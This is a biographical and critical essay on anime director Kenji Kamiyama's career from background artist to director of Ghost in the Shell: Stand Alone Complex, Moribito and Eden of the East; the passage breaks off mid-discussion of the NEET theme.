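# Kenji Kamiyama: His Career from Background Artist to Film and Television Director

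## From background painter to director, 1985–2002

Kenji Kamiyama (born 20 March 1966) is a Japanese animation director and screenwriter from Saitama Prefecture, north of Tokyo. He is best known for the television series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, which began in 2002 and follows a police unit in a near future where people connect their brains directly to the internet. Unusually for a director, he started out painting backgrounds for other people's films. *Star Wars* and *Gundam* first drew him to the industry, and he has since made animation for *Star Wars* and taken on a *Gundam* series.

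In Japanese animation, the staff of an episode or film work from a storyboard, a drawn plan that sets out every shot. The director is responsible for the whole production and often draws the storyboard. A unit director (*enshutsu*) carries out the director's plan for one episode or part of a film. On a television series, the person in charge of series composition plans the entire story and supervises the scripts, roughly as an American head writer does. Background artists paint the settings behind the characters, and an art director decides how those settings should look and supervises the painting.

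### Studio Fuga and "The Asian Matrix"

Kamiyama's ambition began with *Star Wars*, which he saw as a child. He thought nobody in Japan could make a live-action film of that scale, but he found the story and world of *Mobile Suit Gundam*, a television series about a war between piloted robots, just as compelling. Osmond (2018), in *Who is Kenji Kamiyama?*, quotes him as concluding that animation might let him do what he wanted. He was making his own animated films by high school. According to *Kamiyama Kenji* (2002), a profile from the Japan Media Arts Festival, which has honoured his work, he graduated from the food department of his school, an agricultural and industrial one in Chichibu, then trained as a chef while animating on the side.

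In 1985 Kamiyama joined Studio Fuga, a small studio that specialised in backgrounds, and he later went freelance. Background artists at that time painted on paper, and a camera photographed the paintings with the characters laid over them on transparent sheets. The backgrounds and characters could clash. One complaint at a 1981 roundtable of leading art directors, translated in Animétudes' *Anime background art* (2022), was that the backgrounds had volume while the animation in front of them stayed flat. Artists learned the craft on the job. One artist in Animation Week (2017) describes learning the basics with paint and paper at another background studio, Mechaman, before going freelance, much as Kamiyama did.

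Through Studio Fuga he painted backgrounds for two of the decade's biggest animated films, Katsuhiro Otomo's *Akira* (1988) and Hayao Miyazaki's *Kiki's Delivery Service* (1989). He was one of many background artists. IMDb's crew list for *Akira* includes artists from Baku Production and Ishigaki Production as well as Studio Fuga. He took on more responsibility in the early 1990s, mostly on animation for home video. Anime News Network's *Kenji Kamiyama* lists him as art director of the samurai fantasy *The Hakkenden* and the science-fiction titles *Burn Up!* and *Genocyber*. He also painted backgrounds for five episodes of *Genocyber*. On the film *Roujin Z* (1991), he assisted the art director, Hiroshi Sasaki, under the director Hiroyuki Kitakubo, who later filmed Kamiyama's first screenplay.

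By then he wanted to direct. As an amateur he had been happy drawing in-betweens, which fill the gaps between an animator's main poses, and for a while he thought doing the artwork would be enough. In *Kenji Kamiyama*, an interview for his later studio, Production I.G, he recalled realizing that in commercial animation only a director gets to do what he really wants. He took drafts to Sony and the film company Shochiku, but they mostly did not take him seriously. He came to think he had been naive, since nobody takes notice of an inexperienced freelancer.

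Kamiyama read the first collected volume of *Ghost in the Shell*, Masamune Shirow's manga about cyborg police and computer networks, when it came out in 1991, and the amount of information in each panel overwhelmed him. The manga influenced a proposal he remembers making in the 1990s. *Kenji Kamiyama on "Ghost in the Shell"* (Asahara, 2024) records its title as "The Asian Matrix" and its subject as a girl who works as an internet detective in a chaotic Asia. The American film *The Matrix* did not yet exist, and Kamiyama took the word to mean information that connects horizontally and vertically.

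The material came from his own evenings online. He subscribed to NIFTY, an early Japanese service that brought email and chat to home computers, and was fascinated by how people became someone else there. Men took on female personas, and users told online friends things they would never have told friends they met in person. Executives understood the idea of an action series with a girl private detective, but they could not imagine how to put the internet into a cartoon, and they lost interest. The proposal's date is a little uncertain. Kamiyama first places it around the time he was reading the manga, but in the interview's second part he tells Asahara that he had submitted a project influenced by the manga four or five years before *Stand Alone Complex* came his way. If he meant the same one, it belongs nearer the middle of the decade.

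### Oshii's workshop and *Blood*

Around 1994 Kamiyama began directing animated segments for video games. Two years later he joined a course that the director Mamoru Oshii was holding at Production I.G, a Tokyo animation studio. Oshii had recently made the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) there, after two films in the police-robot series *Patlabor*. According to Patten's article *Blood*, about the film that came out of the course, the studio's co-founder, Mitsuhisa Ishikawa, had asked Oshii to find fresh talent. The participants became known as Team Oshii and the course as Oshiijuku, roughly "Oshii's private school".

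Kamiyama told the animation website Full Frontal in 2017 that fans had made more of Oshii's group than it was. Oshii wanted young people in production, who were too busy with daily work to think beyond it, to learn how to start, present and pitch a project. He did not teach directing, and Kamiyama described the group as training for producers. It met once a week for a month, and Oshii set a topic each time. Members had to prepare their projects outside working hours. There was no budget, so anyone who wanted an illustrator to draw concept art paid for it themselves. Oshii immediately dropped anyone who ignored the topic or submitted work late.

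Kamiyama had a day job, and he says in a documentary quoted by Patten that he always stayed up all night before the due date. Four people lasted to the end. In 2017 Kamiyama could name himself, the writer Junichi Fujisaku and the artist Masatsugu Arakawa, but he had forgotten the fourth.

Patten describes a slower process, in which the members spent several weeks on the basics, then turned to their own plans, and about a year passed before anything of *Blood* appeared. Perhaps the members who remained kept meeting after the first month. Patten also dates the start of the course to 1998, while Production I.G's profile of Kamiyama dates it to 1996. The earlier year is more likely. Macdonald (2000), in *Production I.G*, reported that when *Blood* premiered in Montreal in July 2000, the studio's international operations director, Maki Terashima, said the project had lasted three years, two of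 them in development. That would put the film's beginnings in 1997.

*Blood: The Last Vampire* combined two of the workshop's proposals. Fujisaku had submitted a project with a picture of a young woman in school uniform, angrily brandishing a sword. The group thought the story was weak but liked the picture. Kamiyama then proposed a plot titled "The Last Vampire", and the others felt that Fujisaku's heroine, Saya, was the lead it needed. Ishikawa was looking for a new production, so Oshii suggested that he, Fujisaku and Kamiyama develop the idea into a serious plan. Oshii built a larger thriller plot around it, in which a secret organisation hunts shape-shifting monsters that prey on people. The plan became a film, a novel by Oshii and a PlayStation 2 game, under a rule that nobody interfered with anyone else's part. Kitakubo directed the film. According to Patten, Fujisaku and Kamiyama finished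 the screenplay together, but the credit went to Kamiyama.

In the film, Saya hunts the monsters on an American base in Japan in 1966, as the base prepares for the Vietnam War. Ishikawa suggested the setting, according to Osmond, who finds it typical of the politically loaded situations in Kamiyama's later work. In 2001, however, Kamiyama denied any political statement. He told Ellis and Reyes (2001), in *Kenji Kamiyama on Anime*, that Japan is an island country without land borders, so the fences of the American bases are its only real borderline, and he wanted the tension of that line. Saya wears a sailor suit so that viewers of Japanese animation will immediately recognise her as the vampire hunter. The uniform was also meant to look wrong, because everyone else at the base school wears ordinary clothes and Saya has misjudged her surroundings.

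The film runs for 48 minutes and ends without explaining who Saya is. Kamiyama had conceived it as the second of three videos, with the first set just after the Second World War and the third in the 1990s, which explains why it seems to begin partway through a story. Kitakubo told Patten that the film was short because the studio's hardware and software could not have maintained the quality for longer. *Blood* was Production I.G's first fully digital feature, meaning that artists still drew by hand but did all the inking and colouring by computer. It cost US$4.5 million, part of which came from the Japanese government. American critics admired the look, though one warned that audiences who expected closure might feel cheated. In Japan, it won the top animation prize at the Japan Media Arts Festival. In the festival's *Blood the Last Vampire*, the jury praised the composition of the pictures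 and the restrained digital technique but did not mention the script.

### *Jin-Roh* and *MiniPato*

In these years Kamiyama worked regularly at the studio on *Jin-Roh: The Wolf Brigade* (1999), a hand-drawn feature set in an imaginary post-war Japan. A police trooper sees a young woman blow herself up and then grows close to someone who appears to be her sister. Hiroyuki Okiura directed the film and drew the storyboard, and Anime News Network's *Jin-Roh* credits Kamiyama as unit director. Many English texts, including the studio's later profile, Production I.G's *Interview with Kenji Kamiyama (1)*, call him the "animation director" instead, which is probably a loose translation. A studio publicist explains in Peko's *Blood+ Production Report (2)* that animation direction is part of the drawing work. On *Jin-Roh*, Tetsuya Nishio and Toshiyuki Inoue supervised the drawing. The studio's earlier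 profile calls Kamiyama "sequence director", which is closer.

During production he also interviewed his colleagues for the studio's website, and the English versions are kept in *Interviews*, on the fan archive Dan42's Jin-Roh Lair. The interviews show him getting used to slower work than television, where, he told Nishio, there is no time to think, debate or worry. Okiura wanted the characters without the usual painted shadows, and Kamiyama admitted he had always feared such pictures would look cheap until he saw film tests.

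He then moved to television. He drew storyboards for four episodes of the robot series *Medabots* and directed three of them, wrote three scripts for the western fantasy *Wild Arms*, and storyboarded animation for another video game. He later described these as smaller jobs.

His first credit as director was *MiniPato* (2002), a set of three comic shorts from the world of *Patlabor*. Each runs for 12 minutes, and cinemas showed a different one each week alongside the third *Patlabor* film. The characters are digital but look like squat cardboard cut-outs, and Production I.G's *MiniPato* calls the result a "Digital Paper Puppet Theatre". The shorts have very little plot. Captain Goto lectures on the weapons of the police robots, the mechanic Shiba praises their robot through a history of robot animation, and Captain Nagumo reveals the truth about the unit's kitchen, including its dried fish.

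Oshii wrote the scripts and produced the sound for the *MiniPato* shorts. *Mini Patlabor to the Rescue* (Macdonald, 2001), an early news report, presented them as Oshii's latest project and did not mention Kamiyama. Kamiyama thought he was a good substitute for Oshii while Oshii was away, and was sure that audiences would have believed an Oshii credit at the end. The one slip he noticed was in the character of Goto, whom Oshii had modelled on the Studio Ghibli producer Toshio Suzuki. Kamiyama did not know Suzuki, so he directed Goto as a mixture of Oshii and Ishikawa.

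### How far he was Oshii's pupil

Writers on anime usually describe Kamiyama as Oshii's protégé, as does the studio's later profile. Speaking to Osmond in 2012, Ishikawa compared the pair to Obi-Wan Kenobi and Darth Vader. He said Kamiyama had begun as a student who wanted to make the same kind of films as his master, and the two were now becoming rivals on the same level. Five years later Kamiyama told Full Frontal that he had never worked with Oshii and so could not have learned technique from him. He said he had studied Oshii's films on his own and put his thoughts about them into his workshop project. Oshii noticed, he said, and in the discussions that followed he learned about drama and how to include philosophy in a work.

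The denial is wrong if taken literally, since the two men developed *Blood* together and Kamiyama directed *MiniPato* from Oshii's script. It makes more sense as a statement about the craft of directing. Anime News Network's list of Kamiyama's credits includes no film on which he was Oshii's unit director or assistant, the jobs in which a master would normally train a successor. On *Jin-Roh*, Oshii was only the writer. He told Kamiyama in their interview that he had badly wanted to direct it, but the producers had told him to stay out of the way, and he had begged to be allowed at least to write it. He did not want to see the work in progress, and the director Kamiyama watched from day to day was Okiura.

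Kamiyama learned from Oshii mostly as a viewer. In asianbeat's *Kamiyama Kenji*, he said that he admired *Urusei Yatsura 2: Beautiful Dreamer* (1984) for the second plot running behind the main one, and that he believed Oshii was the first to bring a political theme into anime. According to Osmond, Kamiyama named Oshii as the reason he became a director. By his own account, he set out to copy Oshii completely when he made *Stand Alone Complex*, but found that he could not. It is fair to call him Oshii's pupil in this sense, though not his apprentice.

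Accounts differ on how much Oshii was involved in the second *Ghost in the Shell* series, *S.A.C. 2nd Gig* (2004). Production I.G's *Ghost in the Shell* credits him with the story concept, and the studio's overview, Production I.G's *S.A.C. 2nd Gig*, describes him as contributing ideas from the initial planning onwards. Kamiyama has said that during the four years he spent on the two series he tried to avoid speaking with Oshii, and did not ask for his ideas even when he had questions. Yet in the same interview he recalls discussing the theme of the second series with Oshii and deciding that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they could not avoid the subject of war. Most likely he involved Oshii in the planning, which Oshii had taught him to do in 1996, and kept his distance while writing and directing.

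## Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex, 2002–2006

Masamune Shirow began the manga *Ghost in the Shell* in 1989. It follows Public Security Section 9, a small unit that investigates cybercrime and terrorism in a Japan where many people have artificial bodies and networked "cyberbrains". A person's "ghost" is something like a soul, the part that no machine can supply. The unit's field leader, Major Motoko Kusanagi, has an entirely artificial body. In his 1995 film, Oshii made her a solitary figure who doubts her own identity. She hunts a hacker called the Puppet Master, discovers that it is a mind that emerged on the network, and finally merges with it.

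Around 2000 Production I.G started on Oshii's sequel, *Innocence*, and wanted a television series to maintain interest during the four years the film would take. In his 2024 interview with Asahara, Kamiyama guessed that every prominent candidate had refused to direct it before Ishikawa came to him. The series would have to compete with a film that was absorbing the studio's resources, it had to be on air within three years, and most people thought *Ghost in the Shell* could not work on television. Kamiyama told Ishikawa that he could make as many episodes as they needed, and saw the setting as something like the *Star Wars* galaxy, with room for any number of stories. Still, he recalls in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 10* that he would have been honoured if video shops had given the DVDs even a small corner of the Oshii shelf.

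### A separate world

*Stand Alone Complex* is set in 2030, in a world where Kusanagi did not meet the Puppet Master in 2029. According to Production I.G's history of the franchise, *Into the Network*, this world is parallel to those of the manga and the film, and Kamiyama thought of the series as "a relative" of the two. He could therefore borrow from either without staying consistent with it. His Kusanagi leads Section 9 without the self-doubt she has in the film, and he asked the voice actors to play the team as if they were 15 years younger than in the film. He kept some of the manga's humour but did not suddenly distort the characters' faces and bodies for a joke, as the manga does.

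Kamiyama cared most about changing the characters' reasons for doing police work. Shirow's officers are cynics who might rescue someone and then tell them off. Kamiyama wanted them to have a plain sense of justice, so that he could set it against an opponent who was also protesting society's wrongs. He told the staff to make "*Ghost in the Shell* for the living room screen", which people who had found the manga overwhelming could enjoy. Some of those involved objected that this was no longer *Ghost in the Shell*.

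The first series began on the Japanese satellite service SkyPerfecTV! on 1 October 2002 and ran for 26 episodes. It cost 800 million yen, or about 31 million an episode, which the studio describes as a record for a single television series. "Standalone" episodes each tell a complete story, while "complex" episodes advance one long investigation. The title card has a green background for standalone episodes and a blue one for complex episodes.

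### The writers

Production I.G credits Kamiyama as "Director / Chief Writer", so he was in charge of both the scripts and how the staff turned them into episodes. His writers included Junichi Fujisaku, his colleague from Oshii's workshop, as well as Dai Sato, Shotaro Suga and a beginner, Yoshiki Sakurai. According to Japan Expo's *Yoshiki SAKURAI*, a convention biography, Sakurai was still an economics student at Tokyo University when he joined, and had won prizes for a paper on Japanese animation. He wrote eight episodes. In one of the earliest, "Android and I", the characters speak almost entirely in quotations from Jean-Luc Godard's film *Breathless*.

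Sakurai explains the team's method in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 3*. The writers noted each thing they wanted in a story on a 13 by 18 centimetre card. At first the cards described separate incidents, and the writers looked for ways to link them. They then drafted a script, picked out its main elements and built a new script from those, repeating this many times. Sakurai found plot easier than the characters' behaviour. He would ask whether Togusa, the unit's family man, would really phone home in the middle of a case, because one wrong guess could make the whole story unconvincing.

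Accounts differ on how long the planning took. In August 2002 Sakurai and others at Production I.G told Anime News Network that the synopsis alone had taken five months, when a television series usually had three months from start to broadcast. Kamiyama told Asahara that the team had worked out plots for all the episodes about a month after he got the job, but he was speaking more than twenty years later and may have meant rough outlines. Shirow supplied plots for several episodes, sketched characters and machines, and approved every script. Kamiyama says he ended up rewriting almost everything himself, from scripts to storyboards. Suga's remark in Production I.G's *Behind the Scenes Part 2* that the series "started with Kamiyama-san and ends with Kamiyama-san" supports his account.

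### The Laughing Man

The first series follows a long investigation into a hacker known as the Laughing Man. Six years before the story begins, he learned that the makers of micromachines, tiny devices used in medicine, had worked with the government to suppress a cure that was cheaper than their own treatment for a disease that afflicts people with cyberbrains. He abducted the head of one company and tried to make him confess on live television. He also hacked every camera and artificial eye at the scene so that witnesses saw a smiling cartoon logo in place of the hacker's face. The executive did not confess, and the hacker disappeared.

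The companies and several politicians then used the Laughing Man's image as a famous corporate terrorist to win public support and money. Much of what the public believes about him is therefore an official invention. Ordinary people copy him too. When someone threatens a senior police officer in his name, several people with no connection to one another try to carry out the threat. Section 9 looks for a conspiracy, or a virus controlling them all, but most of them have acted on their own.

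The series calls this a stand alone complex, in which people act alike, as if following a plan, without a leader or a true original to copy. Near the end, the hacker, who had seemed to be the original, reveals that he was copying too. He had found someone else's blackmail letter on the network, containing the evidence about the cure, and decided to act on it. Nobody knows who wrote the letter. The imitators are copying a public image that came from the letter, a failed kidnapping and a good deal of government publicity.

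Kamiyama told Production I.G that when he chose the title *Stand Alone Complex*, he was thinking of the trouble people would face if they relied too heavily on the network. Someone who reads only text messages fills the gaps with assumptions, and if many people fill them in the same way, the result can be dangerous. The title's wider meaning came to him as he wrote.

When Section 9 tries to publish the truth at the end of the series, the cabinet labels its officers terrorists and disbands the unit by force. They end up in much the same position as the Laughing Man, whom they were chasing. Kamiyama thought their work and his crime were fundamentally the same, since both sought justice for a crime nobody could see, but the Laughing Man was an ordinary citizen with no authority to do it. The character reminded Kamiyama of his own frustrated teens and twenties.

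### Salinger, an assassination and an unsolved crime

The first series refers throughout to J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*. The Laughing Man's logo includes a line from the book in which the teenage narrator, Holden Caulfield, imagines pretending to be a deaf-mute. Neither Shirow nor Oshii had used the novel. Kamiyama told Osmond in 2010 that from age seventeen to twenty-four he had felt he was Holden Caulfield.

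In the same conversation he named the novelist Yukio Mishima and a political murder from 1960, when Otoya Yamaguchi, a right-wing teenager, stabbed to death Inejiro Asanuma, the leader of the Japan Socialist Party. Kamiyama was struck by the idea that killer and victim were both patriots who wanted the same thing but could not communicate. He drew on this for the Laughing Man and for Kuze, the main antagonist of the second series, who both try to do good but look like terrorists to everyone else. His reading is generous to Yamaguchi, but it helps explain why he gives his criminals good reasons for their crimes.

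Writers often name the Glico-Morinaga case as the model for the Laughing Man, and Kamiyama partly confirms this. In the Production I.G interview, he says he had wanted to get to the bottom of crimes such as this case and the political scandals of the 1980s, and to solve them at least in his stories. In March 1984 armed men abducted Katsuhisa Ezaki, president of the food company Glico, and demanded a billion yen. He escaped after three days. A group that called itself the Monster with 21 Faces, after a villain in a series of detective novels, then wrote to newspapers claiming to have put cyanide in Glico's products. Shops removed the products, and Glico lost more than five billion yen. The group announced that it forgave Glico, then turned to other food companies, including Morinaga. Police circulated a sketch of a "fox-eyed man", which became famous, but they never caught anyone.

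Kamiyama does not say which details he took from the real case, but the abducted company president, the threats that spread through an industry and the face everyone recognises are unlikely to be coincidences. The solution, in which companies and the government profit from the crime, is his own. The studio's summary of the real case does not suggest that either did.

### Did the series foresee WikiLeaks and Snowden?

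In 2017, interviewers from Full Frontal suggested to Kamiyama that he had foretold WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden. WikiLeaks began publishing leaked documents in 2006, and Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists agency files on mass surveillance in 2013. Kamiyama answered that the writers had not intended to anticipate anything. Networks were developing fast, so they asked what would happen if the internet kept growing, and in doing so they "tried to rethink reality". But he said that WikiLeaks came close to what the team had meant by the series' title, and that it felt strange to have made a work that would predict the future.

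The modest half of this answer is more convincing. The series did imagine a secret shared by companies and a state, a lone hacker who tries to expose it, and a public that turns him into a folk hero. But the Laughing Man wants a guilty man to confess on camera, which is an old-fashioned wish, and he has no archive of documents to publish. The real crime behind the story dates from 1984. The fourth episode, in which the police secretly watch their own detectives through devices in their eyes, is closer to Snowden. It was a good guess about what an institution would do with such a technology.

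### War and the Individual Eleven

The studio decided on a second series soon after the first began airing. *S.A.C. 2nd Gig* ran for another 26 episodes from January 2004 to January 2005. Oshii suggested the theme of war and a strong adversary for Section 9.

In the story, two more world wars have driven about three million Asian refugees into Japan, which invited them as cheap labour. The wars are now over and the refugees' work is gone. Many of them live on Dejima, a reclaimed island, where they are angry and close to open revolt. A terrorist group called the Individual Eleven takes hostages. Its members model themselves on the naval officers who assassinated Japan's prime minister in May 1932 and then won public sympathy.

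Section 9 discovers that the group's ideology was planted in its members' minds by a virus. Kazundo Goda, the head of the Cabinet Intelligence Service, has spread the virus and is also stirring up the refugee crisis. He deliberately creates a stand alone complex, whereas the one in the first series arises without anyone planning it, though powerful people take advantage of it. The group's members gather and behead one another, except for Hideo Kuze, whom Goda has not allowed for. Kuze breaks free of the virus and leads the refugees towards independence because he believes in their cause.

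Those deaths recall Mishima, who in 1970 called on soldiers at a Tokyo garrison to rise up, and killed himself by ritual disembowelment when they did not. In *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time* (Fujimura, 2026), Kamiyama said that Mishima's bodybuilding also interested him. He wondered whether a writer who changed his body would also change his thinking, and whether a ghost would change with it. The question is relevant to the series because most of its leading characters have replaced their bodies.

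*2nd Gig* also gives Kusanagi a past. Kamiyama had not understood her in the first series and could find no reason for her actions except that she was the heroine. This time he wrote an episode about her childhood, which was not in the manga, and a love story with Kuze, whom she may have known as a child. He concluded that she had lived through something terrible and felt obliged to use her abilities for other people. In the master's thesis *Ghost Whispers*, Jones (2020) argues that each series confronts her with a figure who mirrors her, and that treasured objects preserve memories that characters with artificial bodies cannot otherwise trust.

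Real events kept coming to resemble the scripts. The Iraq War had started by the time the team was writing the episodes, and Japan sent troops. Sato later explained that he had meant the Individual Eleven episodes as a comment on Japanese voters, who he thought had acted irresponsibly in electing the politicians responsible. While Kamiyama was working on an episode about the refugees' ghetto, militants in Iraq murdered a Japanese traveller. He kept asking his staff to find a way to end the war in the story, but they could not. In the finished series, Kuze dies and Goda is killed before he can defect. The first series had convinced Kamiyama that information spreads and makes people alike, but after the second he thought that good causes seldom spread this way. He looked for a counterexample during production and found none.

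### The Tachikoma

The most hopeful characters in either series are the Tachikoma, Section 9's thinking tanks. They are blue, spider-like vehicles about the size of a car, with childish voices and great curiosity. Shirow designed and named them as successors to similar robots in his manga. Oshii had left those robots out of his film because he found them too cute.

Every night the Tachikoma pool their memories, a process the series calls parallelization, so each one starts the next day remembering what happened to all of them. They develop different characters even though, in theory, they should be identical. In the twelfth episode, one of them slips away and helps a little girl look for her dog. Later the tanks argue about which of them met her, since they all remember it. When Batou, Kusanagi's second-in-command, calls for the tank he always uses, only one raises its hand. As it leaves,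 it realises with surprise that it must have been the one that met the girl.

Batou spoils one of the unit's Tachikoma tanks with natural oil, which affects its neurochip and leads the tanks to develop separate personalities. Kusanagi, worried that the weapons have begun to discuss death, sends them back to the laboratory. Three survive in civilian jobs. When they learn that Batou is in danger, they go to him without orders and die saving him. The unit restores the tanks from backups for *2nd Gig* and lets them keep their separate personalities. At the end of that season, Kusanagi orders them to save the refugees' memories on the network before a nuclear strike. Instead, they stop the strike by sacrificing the satellite that houses their own minds. Another artificial intelligence, watching them, concludes that they have ghosts.

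Kamiyama has explained the individuality of the Tachikoma tanks in two ways. After *2nd Gig* he said that true individuality stands out only when everyone has shared all their information, and compared this to his own attempt to copy Oshii, which had shown him where the two of them differed. In 2026 he told Oshii that the tanks differed because they had bodies, and that physical differences would survive any amount of copying. The second explanation fits the story of Batou's oil, but it fits the sequel less well, because the Tachikoma first return there as figures on the network, without bodies, and each already has its own name. The first explanation also makes them the opposite of the Laughing Man's imitators, who become the same even though they are strangers who hardly communicate.

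### *Solid State Society*

In 2006 Kamiyama made *Solid State Society*, a 105-minute television film. It took a year and cost 360 million yen, nearly three times as much per minute as the first series. He had not been sure he could make a sequel, since he felt he had already done everything he wanted to. He wrote the script with Suga and Sakurai.

The film takes place in 2034. Kusanagi has resigned, and Togusa leads a much larger Section 9. The team finds that some 20,000 children have vanished from the records. A hacker known as the Puppeteer has been taking abused children from their parents and registering them as the heirs of rich, childless old people, who lie connected to automatic nursing machines. The Puppeteer turns out to be the combined minds of these old people, perhaps with part of Kusanagi's unconscious among them. Meanwhile, a nationalist politician has been using the system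 to raise a future elite.

*Solid State Society* takes the idea of the stand alone complex a step further. The Laughing Man's imitators acted separately, but here the shared will has an organisation behind it and uses kidnapping to carry out a well-meaning social policy that no one voted for. It even makes Togusa drive his own daughter to a hospital to give her up. Kamiyama called the film the most political of the three works. He chose kidnapping partly as a reply to *Innocence*, which he thought had focused less on the victims than on the artificial bodies that held copies of them, and he felt it was time to grow away from Oshii. The title has two meanings. A character uses the transistor, a solid-state device, as a metaphor for the elderly, but the phrase also describes a society that has become a set of devices and in which people have stopped caring for one another.

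He also wanted to bring Kusanagi back in a cheerful mood, closer to Shirow's character. He found this so difficult that he did not manage it until seven minutes before the end titles, and even then she does not say she wants to return. A stereoscopic 3D version with a new opening sequence reached Japanese cinemas in March 2011.

### Reception

Anime News Network previewed the first series on 11 October 2002, ten days after its premiere, and praised its backgrounds and the "vivid, thriving life" it gave to Shirow's world. According to Production I.G's profile of Kamiyama, the series won an Excellence Prize at that year's Japan Media Arts Festival. *Solid State Society* later won the Jury Prize at the 21st Digital Content Grand Prix. By the studio's count, the two series sold more than 1.3 million DVDs in Japan. Each series filled many discs, so the number of buyers was much smaller. In North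 America, each volume was selling over 100,000 copies. The studio also re-edited each series into a film of more than two and a half hours, with some new shots and newly recorded dialogue.

Critics usually preferred the Laughing Man episodes to the standalone ones. Some found the standalone episodes dull, while others thought they gave the characters room to develop. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* admires the Tachikoma but finds the end of the first series anticlimactic. It prefers the ending of *2nd Gig* but complains of uneven pacing, too much explanation, a shortage of female characters and the Major's scanty clothes. Reviewers also liked *Solid State Society* but had reservations about the amount of talk. Carl Kimlinger, reviewing it for Anime News Network, gave it a B and called it "wordy, confusing and somewhat bloodless".

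Kamiyama regards the series as the turning point of his career. When he travelled to New York for work after it had aired there, an airport employee recognised him, and he saw people in the street with Laughing Man stickers on their bags.

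## Moribito, Eden of the East and the feature films, 2007–2017

After almost six years working on *Ghost in the Shell*, Kamiyama took on a fantasy, a genre he had decided never to work in. He thought it suited books better than animation, where the staff have to invent everything on screen, from chopsticks to huge buildings. Nahoko Uehashi's novel *Guardian of the Spirit* (1996) changed his mind. In Production I.G's *Interview with director Kenji Kamiyama*, he said its characters were so solid and down to earth that he came to believe a fantasy could portray real people.

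### *Moribito: Guardian of the Spirit*

Moribito began in April 2007 on a satellite channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and ran for 26 episodes. Its heroine is Balsa, a wandering bodyguard who fights with a spear. Eight men died so that she could grow up, and she has vowed to save eight lives in return. She rescues a young prince, Chagum, and learns that his father, the emperor, has ordered his death. The boy carries the egg of a water spirit, which the court believes will bring disaster. Balsa hides him among ordinary people, and he has to learn how they live.

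Kamiyama adapted only the first of Uehashi's novels and greatly expanded its middle. He admitted that the added stories made him very nervous, because he did not want a dull episode to disappoint readers of the book. He also changed the purpose of some of her details. Uehashi describes food at length, while Kamiyama used meals to show how prosperous the country was. He made the colours much richer than in *Stand Alone Complex* to suggest an East Asian landscape full of water, and the first episode lingers on terraced rice fields. Osmond finds the result thoroughly Asian, unlike many anime fantasies, and as detailed as Kamiyama's future Japan.

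Ishikawa told Osmond that Kamiyama's Balsa was very similar to Motoko Kusanagi, "effectively extending the same female character". Both are professional fighters whom everyone around them relies on. But Uehashi had created Balsa six years before *Stand Alone Complex*. In Production I.G's *Interview with novelist Nahoko Uehashi*, she said she could not bear the cliché that children lose something important by growing up, and wanted to show an adult whose experience allows her to protect someone. She thought Kamiyama's Balsa was exactly what she had intended. Kamiyama had struggled throughout the first *Ghost in the Shell* series to find a reason for Kusanagi's actions. Balsa already had a reason for hers, and she also has a child to bring up, which gives her a tenderness that Kusanagi rarely shows.

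Uehashi called the series wonderful "from the bottom of my heart", though she said so on the studio's own website, before viewers had seen most of it. The jury of the Japan Media Arts Festival recommended it that year. In the United States, the cable block Adult Swim showed the first ten episodes twice, dropped the series without explanation in January 2009, then broadcast the whole series starting that summer.

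### *Eden of the East*

Kamiyama wrote an original story for his next series, *Eden of the East*, which ran for 11 episodes from April to June 2009. It aired in Noitamina, a late-night Fuji TV slot aimed at people who did not usually watch animation. Until then the slot had shown only adaptations. Its first programme, in 2005, was adapted from *Honey and Clover*, Chica Umino's manga about art students, and Kamiyama asked Umino to design his characters as a tribute to it. He told Full Frontal that it helped to know her personally, because manga artists are usually too busy with their own work. Kamiyama thought her soft, rounded faces worked, though they are an odd match for a political thriller. They make the hero seem trustworthy even though viewers have little reason to believe him.

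The story begins on 22 November 2010, when ten missiles hit Japan and apparently kill nobody. People call the attack "Careless Monday", and according to the outline in Production I.G's *Eden of the East*, almost everyone soon forgets it. Three months later Saki Morimi, a student on a graduation trip, gets into trouble outside the White House, and a young Japanese man rescues her. He is naked, has lost his memory, and is holding a gun and a mobile phone with 8.2 billion yen of credit. He picks the name Akira Takizawa from a pile of false passports and flies home with her.

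Takizawa gradually discovers that he is one of twelve people, the Seleção, whom an unseen "Mr. Outside" has chosen to save Japan. Each received ten billion yen and a phone bearing the words "noblesse oblige". To spend the money, a player calls Juiz, a concierge with a polite female voice who turns out to be an artificial intelligence. Juiz will arrange almost anything for a price, including bribes and murders. Players may save the country however they like, but only one can win. One of the twelve, the "Supporter", will eliminate anyone who spends everything without succeeding, uses the money selfishly or does nothing.

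Most of the fun comes from seeing what different people do with such a phone. A former surgeon pays for medical care on a scale he could never have managed on his own. A detective wastes nearly all his money, then steals Takizawa's phone, but Juiz will not let him use it. A businesswoman murders rapists and has Juiz clear up the evidence. Two other players are responsible for the missiles. Ryo Yuki wants revenge on a society that he feels has cheated him, while Daiju Mononobe, a former bureaucrat, believes that prosperity has made Japan apathetic and that a large enough attack will revive it.

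Takizawa eventually learns what he did before he lost his memory. He had gathered 20,000 young people not in education, employment or training, known in Japan by the English acronym NEETs, and they helped him clear the target areas before the missiles landed. The public then suspected the NEETs of terrorism. Takizawa took the blame, shipped them to Dubai and had his own memory erased. Like the Laughing Man and Kuze, he means well, but the public takes him for a terrorist. In the last episode, the NEETs return as sixty more missiles approach. Takizawa calls them to the roof of a shopping mall and tells them to send in ideas for stopping the attack. Juiz carries out their answer by having the armed forces shoot the missiles down.

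The scene on the roof looks like Kamiyama's reply to his earlier pessimism. While making *2nd Gig*, he had looked for a good cause that spread through a crowd as easily as a bad one, and had found none. In this scene he invented one, though it depends on a leader, an enormous budget and a supercomputer that carries out orders. Saki's friends offer a more modest version of the same hope. They run a small company, also called Eden of the East, built around a phone program that recognises whatever the camera is pointed at and displays what other users have written about it.

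Kamiyama told Osmond that he had borrowed from *The Bourne Identity*, a thriller about an amnesiac spy, and from Hitchcock's plots about a man caught up in a mystery. Viewers also saw the series as his interpretation of Oshii's *Patlabor 2*. He accepted that some of the film had probably stayed with him, but said he wasn't thinking of it when he made the series.

### Young people and work

In 2010 Kamiyama explained several times why he had written about NEETs. He told Osmond that before Japan's economic growth, nobody expected wealth to make people unhappy. But people judge their happiness by comparing themselves with others, he said, so being rich does not make the young content or give them a reason to work. Life feels flat, and they secretly start to wish for something surprising to happen, "whether good or bad", so that they can feel alive. This explains why people find the missile attack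 on Careless Monday mildly exciting.

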